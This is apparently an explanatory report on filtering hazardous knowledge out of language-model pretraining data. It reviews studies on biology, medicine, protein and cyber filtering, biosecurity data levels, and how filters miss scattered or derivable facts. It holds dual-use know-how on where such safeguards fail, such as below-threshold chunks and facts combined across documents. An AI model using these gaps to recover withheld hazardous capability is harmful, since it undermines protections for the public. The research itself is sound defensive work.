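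Each document that a filter misses matters more when the model is larger. In the formula from Smith and colleagues, a tenfold drop in the number of works on a topic lowers recall as much as a roughly twofold drop in parameters, because 10 to the power 0.46/1.48 is about 2. If the same relationship held for filtering, a developer who doubled the size of a model would have to cut the remaining documents on a topic to about a tenth to keep recall the same. This is at best a rough guide, because the formula compares different topics rather than the same topic before and after filtering.

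Suppose 200 documents contain a certain measurement and a filter removes 95% of them. Ten remain, so training on the corpus four times exposes the model to the measurement 40 times. A small model that needs 100 exposures doesn't learn it, so the filter appears to work. A larger model that needs only 20 learns it from the same filtered corpus. Developers often test filters on small models because training large ones is expensive, but a filter that passes such a test may still leave enough copies for the model they intend to release to learn the fact.

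## How do training-data filters judge what is too specific?

A filter scores each page on its subject, its vocabulary, its resemblance to pages that people have already labelled as hazardous, or the number of exact names and values it contains. These features are easier to detect than a particular measurement, but a filter that relies on them can leave ten copies of that measurement in a corpus.

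Suppose a developer wants to keep a model from learning to open padlocks, and deletes every page with at least two terms from a list that includes "shackle", "dial" and "locksmith". The filter will delete a chapter that works out the three-wheel mechanism from the physics of levers, and the obituary of a locksmith who collected antique dials. But it will keep a note that reads "Locker 14: 12, 31, 7", which contains none of the listed words but gives a code that can't be derived from physics.

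A longer list wouldn't solve this, because whether something can be derived depends on the reasoner and on the rest of the corpus. A filter that scores pages one at a time has no information about either, and neither does a filter that scores single tokens, such as Rathi and Radford's.

### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues describe a filter for hazardous text in unusual detail in a paper that appeared in August 2025 and at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They started from WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote its biology questions to test knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The benchmark's makers also collected 24,453 research papers on these proxy subjects, including the papers behind the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology.

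The filter's first stage is a word list. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read 15,231 of the proxy papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. The researchers kept the 6,178 terms for which proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences, so a term could qualify even if it appeared more often in ordinary biology papers. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms, and the filter kept these without further checks.

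A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then checked the documents that the word list had caught. The experts' papers supplied the most reliable labels, but they covered only one kind of writing, and a training corpus may contain the same information in a lecture or a news story. The researchers therefore used one model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another to label about 75,000 web pages that the word list had caught.

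The classifier estimates the probability that a document belongs with the proxy papers. The researchers preferred deleting too much to missing something, so they deleted any document that scored above 0.0105. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same two stages removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 4 million out of about 410 million. The word list on its own removed 8.42%, or roughly 35 million.

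In a test on labelled documents, the word list flagged 98% of the proxy material, but 42% of the documents it flagged were something else. Adding the classifier still left some odd mistakes. Random samples of the two-stage filter's deletions include a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled in 2020 because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during a later wave of the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are probably common. They did not measure the rate on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have been too hard.

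### What the filtered models still knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, included extra science and question-answering text. When they used the classifier in that stage, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had passed, to keep the amount of science about the same.

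A model can answer many WMDP questions correctly without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models got at least half the questions right from the options alone. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly that way, which left 868. They also ran a separate test of 1,076 questions without showing the model the four options together. They measured the probability it gave each answer on its own and counted the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

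| Filter | Proxy questions, options together | Proxy questions, options apart | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list, plus the classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The last column gives scores on MMLU, a test that covers subjects from law to physics. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high-school and college biology separately and found that filtering had only a minor effect. This separation is surprisingly clean for a method that also deletes basketball articles. Supporters of the derivability criterion would hope for this pattern, although the filter produced it by sorting documents by subject.

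The filtered models scored little better than chance when the answer options were presented separately, but still scored about ten points above chance when the options were presented together. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Knowledge of ordinary biology may also help a model rule out wrong options. If so, part of the remaining score would reflect answers derived from what the filter left in.

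The models were small by current standards, and the tests covered only factual knowledge. Within those limits, the effect of filtering was fairly durable, since the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on proxy papers.

The filter did not stop the models from using facts supplied to them. To test this, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of proxy papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for one who had the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. The filter had removed particular facts but left the reading ability and general biology that a model needs to use them. Any filter that meets the derivability criterion will leave a model able to use supplied facts in this way, because half of the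 filter's purpose is to preserve general science.

The 2025 paper played down this weakness, arguing that people who could search for the missing information could also read it themselves. But O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, now thinks that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe. O'Brien can write code without help but still gets much more done by having AI agents run experiments.

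### How a drop of 2.9 points becomes 33%

Chen and colleagues tried to remove a wider range of information than O'Brien's team, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested six ways of scoring documents. The one that needed the least compute measured the density of names from a list of hazardous terms, and it comes closest to a test of specificity.

Another method, holdout loss, compared the predictions of two language models, one of which had been trained on additional hazardous text. It labelled a document hazardous if that model predicted the document much better than the other did. The method would give no weight to a random padlock code, even though a model could not work the code out. Training on other pages about padlocks helps a model predict a phrase like "turn the dial clockwise" but not the numbers that follow, so the method could identify the page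 as hazardous only from the words around the code.

The researchers had no labelled documents to compare the methods on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless examples, and a version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The best method on these documents was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules and ask it to flag violations, which achieved an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

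The ranking did not hold on real data. When the researchers used the larger model to double-check the smaller one's decisions, the language model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic answers, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a short set of instructions. They used the smaller model alone for their main result.

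At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on any of the harmless tests. The questions had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The stated reduction of 33% compares how far each model scored above that level:

- without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- with the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- share remaining: 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67, a reduction of about 33%

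Subtracting 25 makes sense because random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right. If each model answered some questions correctly without guessing and picked one of the four options at random for the rest, the unfiltered model answered about 11.6% of the questions (8.7 / 75) without guessing and the filtered one about 7.7%. But when both scores are close to chance, a small drop in accuracy is a large relative reduction, and a small error in either score can change that reduction considerably. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each score. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction could easily be from 28% to 39%.

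By the same formula, the word list from O'Brien and colleagues removed about 42% of the above-chance score when the answer options were presented together and all of it when they were presented separately. The two studies used different models and targets, so these results don't show that a word list works better than a trained classifier.

Both teams also used WMDP first to build or select their filters and then to test the results. O'Brien's word list came from a collection that included the papers behind the questions. The scores are therefore better evidence that a filter can remove chosen material than that it removed most of what is dangerous, because they don't measure how much of the subject the remaining documents still cover.

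### Levels for biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying pathogen data by what an AI model could learn from it. The scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at each higher level.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data, and no restrictions apply |
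| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, such as which species they can infect |
| 3 | How viruses that are likely to infect humans behave, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | What makes some variants of potentially pandemic human viruses more dangerous than the known natural strains |

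Level 1 consists of sequences and structures on their own. The higher levels consist mostly of functional data, which link a sequence to what it does. Level 1 is like a list of ten thousand padlock codes without locker numbers. Someone could study it and learn that many owners use birthdays. Functional data are like a list that matches the codes to the lockers, which someone could use to open them immediately.

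In principle, the derivability criterion suggests that a developer should guard a viral sequence more closely than measurements of what the sequence does. Chemistry presumably determines what a sequence will do in a fully described cell, but chemistry alone doesn't determine the sequence itself. Bloomfield and colleagues rank the two the other way round because they are concerned with what is practical, and they assume that cells and organisms are too complex and noisy for anyone to predict how a pathogen behaves from its genes alone.

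This assumes that functional data can't be derived from level 1 data, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the assumption could turn out to be wrong. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without any functional data. If models can generalize well enough from large volumes of sequences, the scheme "would require revision". Models could then derive some of the functional data from level 1 data, so restricting functional data would achieve less. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels a set of hypotheses and ask for experiments that include or exclude particular datasets.

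Two developers have already excluded roughly level 1 data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which tests this approach on other protein models, calls filtering "the safeguard of choice" for models of this type. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, excluding viral proteins made ESM3 noticeably worse on virus benchmarks, and Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. So even level 1, the lowest restricted level, contains data that matter for a model's abilities.

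Filtering biological data is simpler than filtering web pages, because sequence databases usually record which organism each entry came from. The developer can filter by that label without a classifier. But the label is a weak indicator of danger. Evo 2's exclusion covers tomato bushy stunt virus because it infects plants, but not Basilisk, the virus with 1,080 proteins in its shell, because it infects bacteria.

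### What developers have said about their own filters

Language model developers' statements from 2025 and 2026 are much vaguer. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's Gemma team mention filtering harmful text. A researcher told Fortune in 2025 that AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright.

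In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for its open-weight model gpt-oss and also cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two performed about equally well on biology tests, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

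This is weak evidence against filtering, because half of the dataset remained. Under Smith and colleagues' formula for recall, halving the number of works on a topic would lower a score of 0.50 only to about 0.47. The comparison is also of little use for judging the filters from GPT-4o, which removed hazardous documents rather than a share of everything on a subject.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic presented their filter as research. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse there, later explained why the company had not found filtering a good fit for chemical and biological weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the model's pretraining data simply as a "general purpose" corpus. The safeguards it lists, including refusal training and input filters, all take effect after pretraining.

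The Chinese company Moonshot AI was more definite in October 2026, when it said it had reduced the ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did this by cutting hacking data, and that it considers the model a rival to the best American models at coding.

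InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) adds that Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from both the training corpus and the environments used for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Its failure rate thus doubled, but it still did better than the previous Kimi model.

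Moonshot chose what to remove by topic, and this topic is hard to separate from the ability it wanted to keep, because finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak" and worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. Another participant in the discussion replied that few developers of open models seemed to be filtering at all.

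### Reviews, exam questions and scattered facts

A review article summarises many studies, so it is usually less specific than the original papers. The random samples from O'Brien and colleagues include the abstract of a review about whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The abstract says that the answer is uncertain and describes two broad kinds of hypothesis. It contains no measurements or procedures, so a filter based on specificity would have kept it. The actual filter presumably removed it for its vocabulary.

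Keeping a review isn't always safe, however, since it might report which of fifty methods worked. Deleting it may not help much if the fifty original papers are still in the corpus, because a capable model could write the review itself. Deletion matters more if the filter has also removed those papers, since the review may then be the only remaining record of their main results.

Textbook problems cause the opposite difficulty, because they are full of exact values that an author may have made up. "A lock has three wheels and a dial of forty numbers. How long would it take to try every code at ten seconds each?" would score high on specificity, but it contains nothing worth hiding, and any student could derive the answer. The problem "Explain why this model of padlock opens when it is frozen" contains no numbers, but it reveals that freezing works.

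O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise proxy material in question form by rewriting papers as exams. This helps the classifier identify the subject, but not tell real values from invented ones, which takes knowledge of the field. The filter also still deletes useful exercises. One sampled deletion is a question and answer about how chemists might make the antibiotic amoxicillin work better against resistant bacteria.

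Facts that are harmless separately but dangerous together are even harder to judge. Suppose one page gives the manufacturer's rule for turning serial numbers into codes, a second lists the serial numbers of a school's padlocks, and a third shows which padlock is on the cabinet of controlled drugs. No single page is enough to open the cabinet, so a filter that scores each page separately could reasonably keep all three.

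The classifier from O'Brien and colleagues could miss such a combination even within one document. It divides long documents into chunks and flags a document only if at least one chunk scores above the threshold, so a document with several suspicious chunks just below the threshold would not be flagged. A lower threshold would catch more fragments, but it would also delete more harmless documents, such as articles about basketball.

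Checking every combination of documents would take far too long. A corpus of 410 million documents contains about 84 million billion pairs, and scoring them at a million a second would take roughly 2,700 years. The padlock example needs three documents, and there are far more sets of three than pairs. A developer could group documents by subject and compare them only within each group. But the rule might be in a repair manual, the serial numbers in a purchasing record and the padlock's location in a fire inspection report, which would probably end up in three different groups.

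## Does general knowledge restore the facts a filter removed?

A model trained on the rule for padlock codes, the list of serial numbers and the fire inspection report might work out the code to the drug cabinet, although no page states it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that language models can infer general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data. If models can do this on a large scale, deleting only the explicit statements of a fact may achieve little.

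Researchers can look for this effect by training two models of the same size, one on all the data and one on filtered data, and repeating the comparison at several sizes. Larger models generally learn more from the same text, so the argument for the derivability criterion leads to two predictions:

- If the removed material is derivable from what remains, larger filtered models should close the gap to unfiltered models of the same size.
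- If the removed material is contingent and nothing else in the data reveals it, the gap should persist or grow, because larger unfiltered models learn more of it while filtered models still have no source for it.

Suppose a small unfiltered model answers 40% of questions about padlocks correctly and a large one answers 80%. If the filtered versions scored 30% and 78%, the large filtered model would seem to have inferred most of what was missing, whereas scores of 30% and 35% would suggest that it had not. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could also narrow with size because the filter missed some of the pages about padlocks.

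### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine but kept biology, and compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens. The token filter could delete a sentence about a fever from a travel memoir and keep the rest. Its small classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can appear on a page about disease or one about computer security.

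The experiments tested two versions of token filtering. In the milder version, medical tokens stay in the text as context, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaces the medical tokens, so the model never receives them. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same harm to performance on medicine.

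Rathi and Radford then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each one predicted medical articles. They estimated that an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the stricter token filter, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering. Both gaps grew with model size, as one would expect if models could not derive the missing material.

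The figure of 7,000 does not mean the filtered model was 7,000 times worse at medicine, because each further improvement in prediction takes more computation than the last. The exact number is also uncertain, because Rathi and Radford probably had to extend their trend line below the smallest model in the series. When developers increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model here would have used about 870 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less computation than the largest would have only about 20 million parameters.

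Other tests confirm that the loss was large. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Their loss was slight in biology and not noticeable in subjects far from medicine. Another language model graded answers to everyday health questions for correctness. The models trained with token filtering scored at least ten times lower than the unfiltered model, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

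These models were still trained on biology, but that did not restore the medical knowledge the filter removed. This result doesn't show whether the missing knowledge was contingent, because the filter removed medical principles and medical facts together. Someone who knows biology might work out why a blocked artery damages the heart, but not the brand name of a drug. The models' scores on medical articles depended on predicting both principles and facts.

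The filtered models did keep a rough outline of medicine. A simple classifier could use a filtered model's internal activity to tell medical text from other text almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But the classifier struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models were mainly separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which requires no knowledge of medicine.

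Larger models were also less affected when a filter removed harmless text by mistake. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a very strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the other text, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. General knowledge can thus survive a filter because many pages repeat it, whether or not the model can derive it.

### Why the gap might grow

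Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They trained the filtered models on ordinary web pages, code, scientific papers and virology, but left out specialised collections on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. As model size increased, the gap widened on the subjects they removed and stayed small on the ones they kept.

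Roland and colleagues measured each gap by finding how far into training the unfiltered model matched the filtered model's final performance. In one of their smaller experiments, which used children's stories sorted by theme, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did after 65% of its training. Most of what happens in a story about a deadline also happens in other stories, so a model can learn it from those.

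They suggest that this explains the trend. A small model improves on almost any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement comes from material specific to the subject, which a filtered model doesn't have. For instance, a model trained on padlock manuals would first learn how instructions usually read, which any manual could teach it, and only later how a particular padlock opens.

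Roland and colleagues offer this only as speculation, and they trained one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. If they are right, the gap can grow whenever training on the remaining text does not lead the model to derive the missing material, even if that material is derivable in principle.

When only half of the training data had labels, their filter had to let unlabelled text through, including restricted text. The filtered models then did as well on the restricted subjects as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. Rathi and Radford likewise found that even a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective. If a future study finds that very large filtered models catch up with unfiltered ones, the researchers will have to check that the filter didn't miss copies of the removed facts before they conclude that the models derived those facts.

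### Proteins with and without viruses

Protein databases make it easier to control what a filter removes. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald and colleagues trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters.

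The team compared an unfiltered set of about 49.5 million protein sequences with four filtered sets. Each exclusion contained the one before it:

- proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences)
- proteins from virus families that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus (0.26%)
- all viral proteins (0.88%)
- all viral proteins and the non-viral proteins that resemble them (4.8%)

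At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only on the unfiltered set and the two most heavily filtered ones.

The table shows how much worse the filtered models were at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. The gaps are in nats, a measure of prediction error based on natural logarithms. A gap of 0.173 nats means the unfiltered model gave the correct amino acid about 19% more probability on average, since *e* to the power 0.173 is about 1.19.

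| Parameters | Gap after removing all viral proteins | Extra gap after also removing their non-viral relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.0121 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.0362 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.0855 |

On non-viral proteins, removing the viral ones never changed the error by more than 0.008 nats.

The last column measures how much a model can learn about missing sequences from their relatives. For the two smallest models, the relatives made no detectable difference. Leaving the relatives in the training data made the widest filter's gap about a seventh smaller at 150 million parameters and about a third smaller at 3 billion. Larger models therefore recovered more from the remaining data, as one would expect if some of the missing material were derivable. But the unfiltered models improved even faster, so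 the gap still grew.

Viral sequences, like hair on a vole, are accidents of history, and here too relatives provided some evidence about the missing case, though other viruses helped less. When the team removed only certain virus families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter models, performance dropped almost entirely on those families, and the families that stayed in the data did not make up for the missing ones.

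More training did not close the gap either. For the 650-million-parameter model with the widest filter, the gap grew from 0.058 nats one sixth of the way through training to 0.147 nats at the end, measured on a separate set of test sequences.

### Predicting the effects of mutations

Filling in amino acids is only an indirect sign of a useful ability, so the team also tested whether the models could predict the effects of mutations. Laboratories measure these effects by changing individual amino acids in a protein. Each model ranked such mutations without having trained on any of the measurements, and the team compared its ranking with the laboratory's. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

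As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' average score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The score of models trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, these filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. The 36% figure is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%, because it comes from 31 sets of measurements, compared with 186 for non-viral proteins.

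General knowledge of proteins gave the filtered models part of the improvement, but most of it required viral sequences. This result fits neither of the two simple predictions.

Retroviruses, a single family of viruses, account for much of the effect. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average score across the 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124. The average drop was 0.342 on the six retrovirus sets, which contributed a little over half of the total drop, and about 0.07 on the other 25. Retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering did any damage on this test. On the test with hidden amino acids, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the damage among families with enough sequences to compare.

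The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses better than any other family, so filtering could reduce performance more on them than on the others. The 36% figure might have been considerably higher or lower with a different selection of viruses.

### Stability and fitness

Some of the mutation measurements are of stability (how well a protein keeps its folded shape), and others are of fitness (such as how well a virus carrying the mutation reproduces). In the two largest models, removing viral proteins hurt predictions of viral fitness more than those of viral stability.

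This is probably because stability depends more on physics and chemistry that all proteins share. Amino acids that repel water tend to sit inside the folded protein, in bacteria as well as viruses, so a model can learn the pattern from non-viral proteins. Fitness also depends on what the protein does and which other molecules it works with, and those are products of a particular evolutionary history. Similarly, anyone who understands metal can predict that a thinner shackle will make a padlock easier to break, but they would also need to know the code to predict whether moving a notch on one wheel will stop the lock from opening.

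This comparison comes closer than any other in these studies to testing the distinction between laws and contingent facts. The models and the missing sequences are the same in both cases, and only the property to be predicted differs. The filter did less damage to predictions of the property that general principles do more to explain. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, nobody could separate the medical principles from the medical facts.

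But the evidence is limited. One collection of viral measurements had 21 sets on fitness and only 6 on stability, and the other had 31 on fitness and 5 on stability. The two kinds of measurement also came from different experiments, so some of the difference between them may reflect which proteins the laboratories chose or how hard each protein was to predict. If most of the retrovirus measurements concerned fitness, the large drop for that family could explain much of the result.

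Stability is also an imperfect proxy for scientific law, as is fitness for contingent fact. A protein's stability depends on its exact sequence, which is contingent, while its fitness, like the functional data in the Biosecurity Data Levels, could presumably be derived from chemistry in principle. The two differ in how much of each prediction a model could base on what it learned from other proteins.

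To test that kind of transfer more directly, the team gave the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest filter additional training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its average score on a set of viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, but the training closed only 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral measurements that the team had chosen to avoid overlap. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, whose lead on the first set shrank from 0.116 to 0.091. General lessons about mutations therefore helped the filtered model slightly more than the unfiltered one, but they made up for only a small part of what it had missed by not training on viral sequences.

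A modest amount of further training on the removed data restores the lost ability, which is why the AI Security Institute describes filtering as effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

### A less encouraging account from Anthropic

Jerry Wei's account of Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons is harder to reconcile with the derivability criterion. Wei reported that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, had "relatively small effects" on what models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, partly because it can update them when users find new jailbreaks.

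A small effect from such a specific filter counts against the criterion, but how much depends on the cause. If the models worked out the missing facts, those facts were derivable after all. If the filter missed copies or paraphrases, a better one might succeed. If the models' ability depended mostly on general science, the specific facts made little difference, and the criterion would fail even if nobody could derive any of the missing facts.

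Wei's account does not contain enough detail to choose between these explanations. Kyle O'Brien, who had led the filtering study based on a word list and a classifier, replied that it left several important questions unanswered:

- How did the loss of dangerous ability compare with the loss of related, useful knowledge?
- Did Anthropic use a simple word list or a filter with several stages?
- Did it replace the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or train the models further on such material to repair the damage?
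- Did the tests resemble textbook questions, or did experts design practical tasks for the models to carry out?
- Did the company run all of these experiments, or infer some of the results from simpler ones?

The question about replacement comes from O'Brien's own project, where substituting general biology for the deleted documents prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. O'Brien still expected simple filters to struggle with narrow targets. Another participant in the discussion suggested that as models get better at generalising, they can infer the missing parts from what they already know. Someone else objected that there seemed to be no evidence for this.

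The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported at the same company was a drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. This account may therefore describe an effect of similar size in different terms, although the two also seem to conflict.

### What could reconcile the results

The encouraging studies used small models, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, though Wei did not say how large Anthropic's were. The gap widened with model size in every study that measured the trend, but nobody has shown that it keeps widening in the largest models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through the filter or from a handful in a prompt. Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

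Document filtering brought Rathi and Radford's model close to chance on medical exams but did much less damage to its answers to everyday health questions, so a developer could judge the same filter a success or a partial failure depending on the test. Practical tasks can also magnify a loss of knowledge. Suppose a task requires five facts, and filtering lowers the chance that a model recalls each one from 90% to 60%. If the chances are independent, its chance of recalling all five falls from about 59% to about 8%, although its score on a test of single facts drops by only 30 points.

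*Tools.* Suppose the model in that example can search the web and finds 95% of the facts it fails to recall. The filtered model then has each fact 98% of the time and all five about 90% of the time, compared with about 98% for the unfiltered model. Search removes most of the filter's effect, even though the model derives nothing. Wei expected filtering to become less useful for this reason as models do more of their own research. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of material too, but Wei said this did not give enough assurance against misuse.

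Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out an entire field of science can work well, but that filtering out a niche topic or a simple tendency such as rudeness does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar contrast between broad domains of knowledge and narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford removed a whole subject, and Maiwald and colleagues removed whole families of proteins, while Wei's discouraging result came from removing only very specific text. In the protein study, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and produced about 1.6 times the gap at 650 million parameters.

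A broad filter does little harm to protein models' knowledge of other proteins, because the models learned almost nothing about those from viral ones. Weapons-related chemistry has much more in common with ordinary chemistry, so a filter broad enough to work may also remove what scientists need. Breadth is probably the most important of these differences for the derivability criterion. Under that criterion, a filter should be narrow and spare general science, but the most encouraging evidence comes from filters that removed general principles and particular facts together.

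### Separating laws from facts in an experiment

None of these studies sorted the removed material by whether a model could derive it. Rathi and Radford sorted tokens by subject, Roland and colleagues sorted text by subject or theme, and Maiwald and colleagues sorted proteins by the organism they came from. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier removed text containing medical knowledge, which may not be the same as the text that gives a model medical ability. The studies also didn't measure anyone's ability to cause harm.

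The main tests also gave models little chance to reason, because they scored the probabilities a model gave to tokens or amino acids, or its answers to fairly short questions. A model that fails such a test might still reach the answer after thousands of tokens of working, as some models in Finzi and colleagues' experiment did once they could write out the intermediate rows.

A better experiment could use astronomy. Researchers would remove from the corpus results that follow from the remaining text, such as eclipse dates and the ratios between planets' years, and values that somebody had to measure, such as the masses of newly discovered asteroids. They would choose the two groups so that both had appeared about equally often and equally prominently. They would then train models of several sizes and ask each for the missing items, first requiring an immediate answer and then allowing progressively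 more time to reason. If derivability matters in the way the criterion assumes, extra reasoning should restore far more of the eclipse dates than of the asteroid masses.

The researchers could also add made-up padlocks with randomly chosen codes to the corpus before filtering it. If models trained on the filtered corpus then gave the right codes more often than chance, the filter must have missed some copies of the codes.

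## Can derivability decide what to remove?

Until someone runs an experiment like the one with eclipse dates and asteroid masses, developers have to choose what to delete without knowing its result. The derivability criterion could give them any of three rules: remove whatever is not a law of nature, whatever does not follow in principle from the remaining text, or whatever a specified reasoner could not work out within a specified budget. A puzzle from battery chemistry shows how much these rules differ.

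In a lithium-ion battery, a liquid called the electrolyte carries lithium between two electrodes, one of which is usually graphite. When researchers used propylene carbonate as the electrolyte's solvent, it corroded the graphite, but ethylene carbonate, a very similar molecule, did not. According to Skoltech's *Easy-peasy* (2024), chemists have proposed many explanations over several decades without agreeing on one. *Explaining the EC–PC disparity in Li-ion batteries* (2024) adds another, based on physical rather than chemical differences between the two solvents.

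A developer who removed everything except laws would probably keep the fact that ethylene carbonate does not damage graphite, because it holds for every sample and would have held for samples nobody made. Yet researchers who knew general chemistry well did not foresee the corrosion. The same rule would delete eclipse dates, which any astronomer can recalculate, and much of an ordinary biology textbook.

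A developer who removed only facts that cannot be derived from scientific laws, even in principle, would keep the solvent fact too, because the behaviour of both molecules presumably follows from quantum mechanics. Nearly every measurement in a chemistry handbook presumably does too. The rule would remove little except constants of nature, random codes and records of past events. A reviewer also could not apply it reliably, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given axioms.

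The rule with a budget would treat the solvent fact as something to remove, because a whole profession had failed to work it out. To apply this rule, a developer has to specify who is reasoning, from what text, with what tools and for how long, and what counts as success. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a trial that would settle most of these details, although it is meant to test whether language models can make discoveries. The tester picks a known result and makes a model forget it, along with its "forget-closure": every paraphrase, every intermediate step and every chain of reasoning that leads to it. The model then has to produce the result from permitted axioms and tools, in a form that a computer can check. For instance, it might have to reinvent a fast method of finding a word in a long text and pass hidden tests. Yang has not yet run such a trial.

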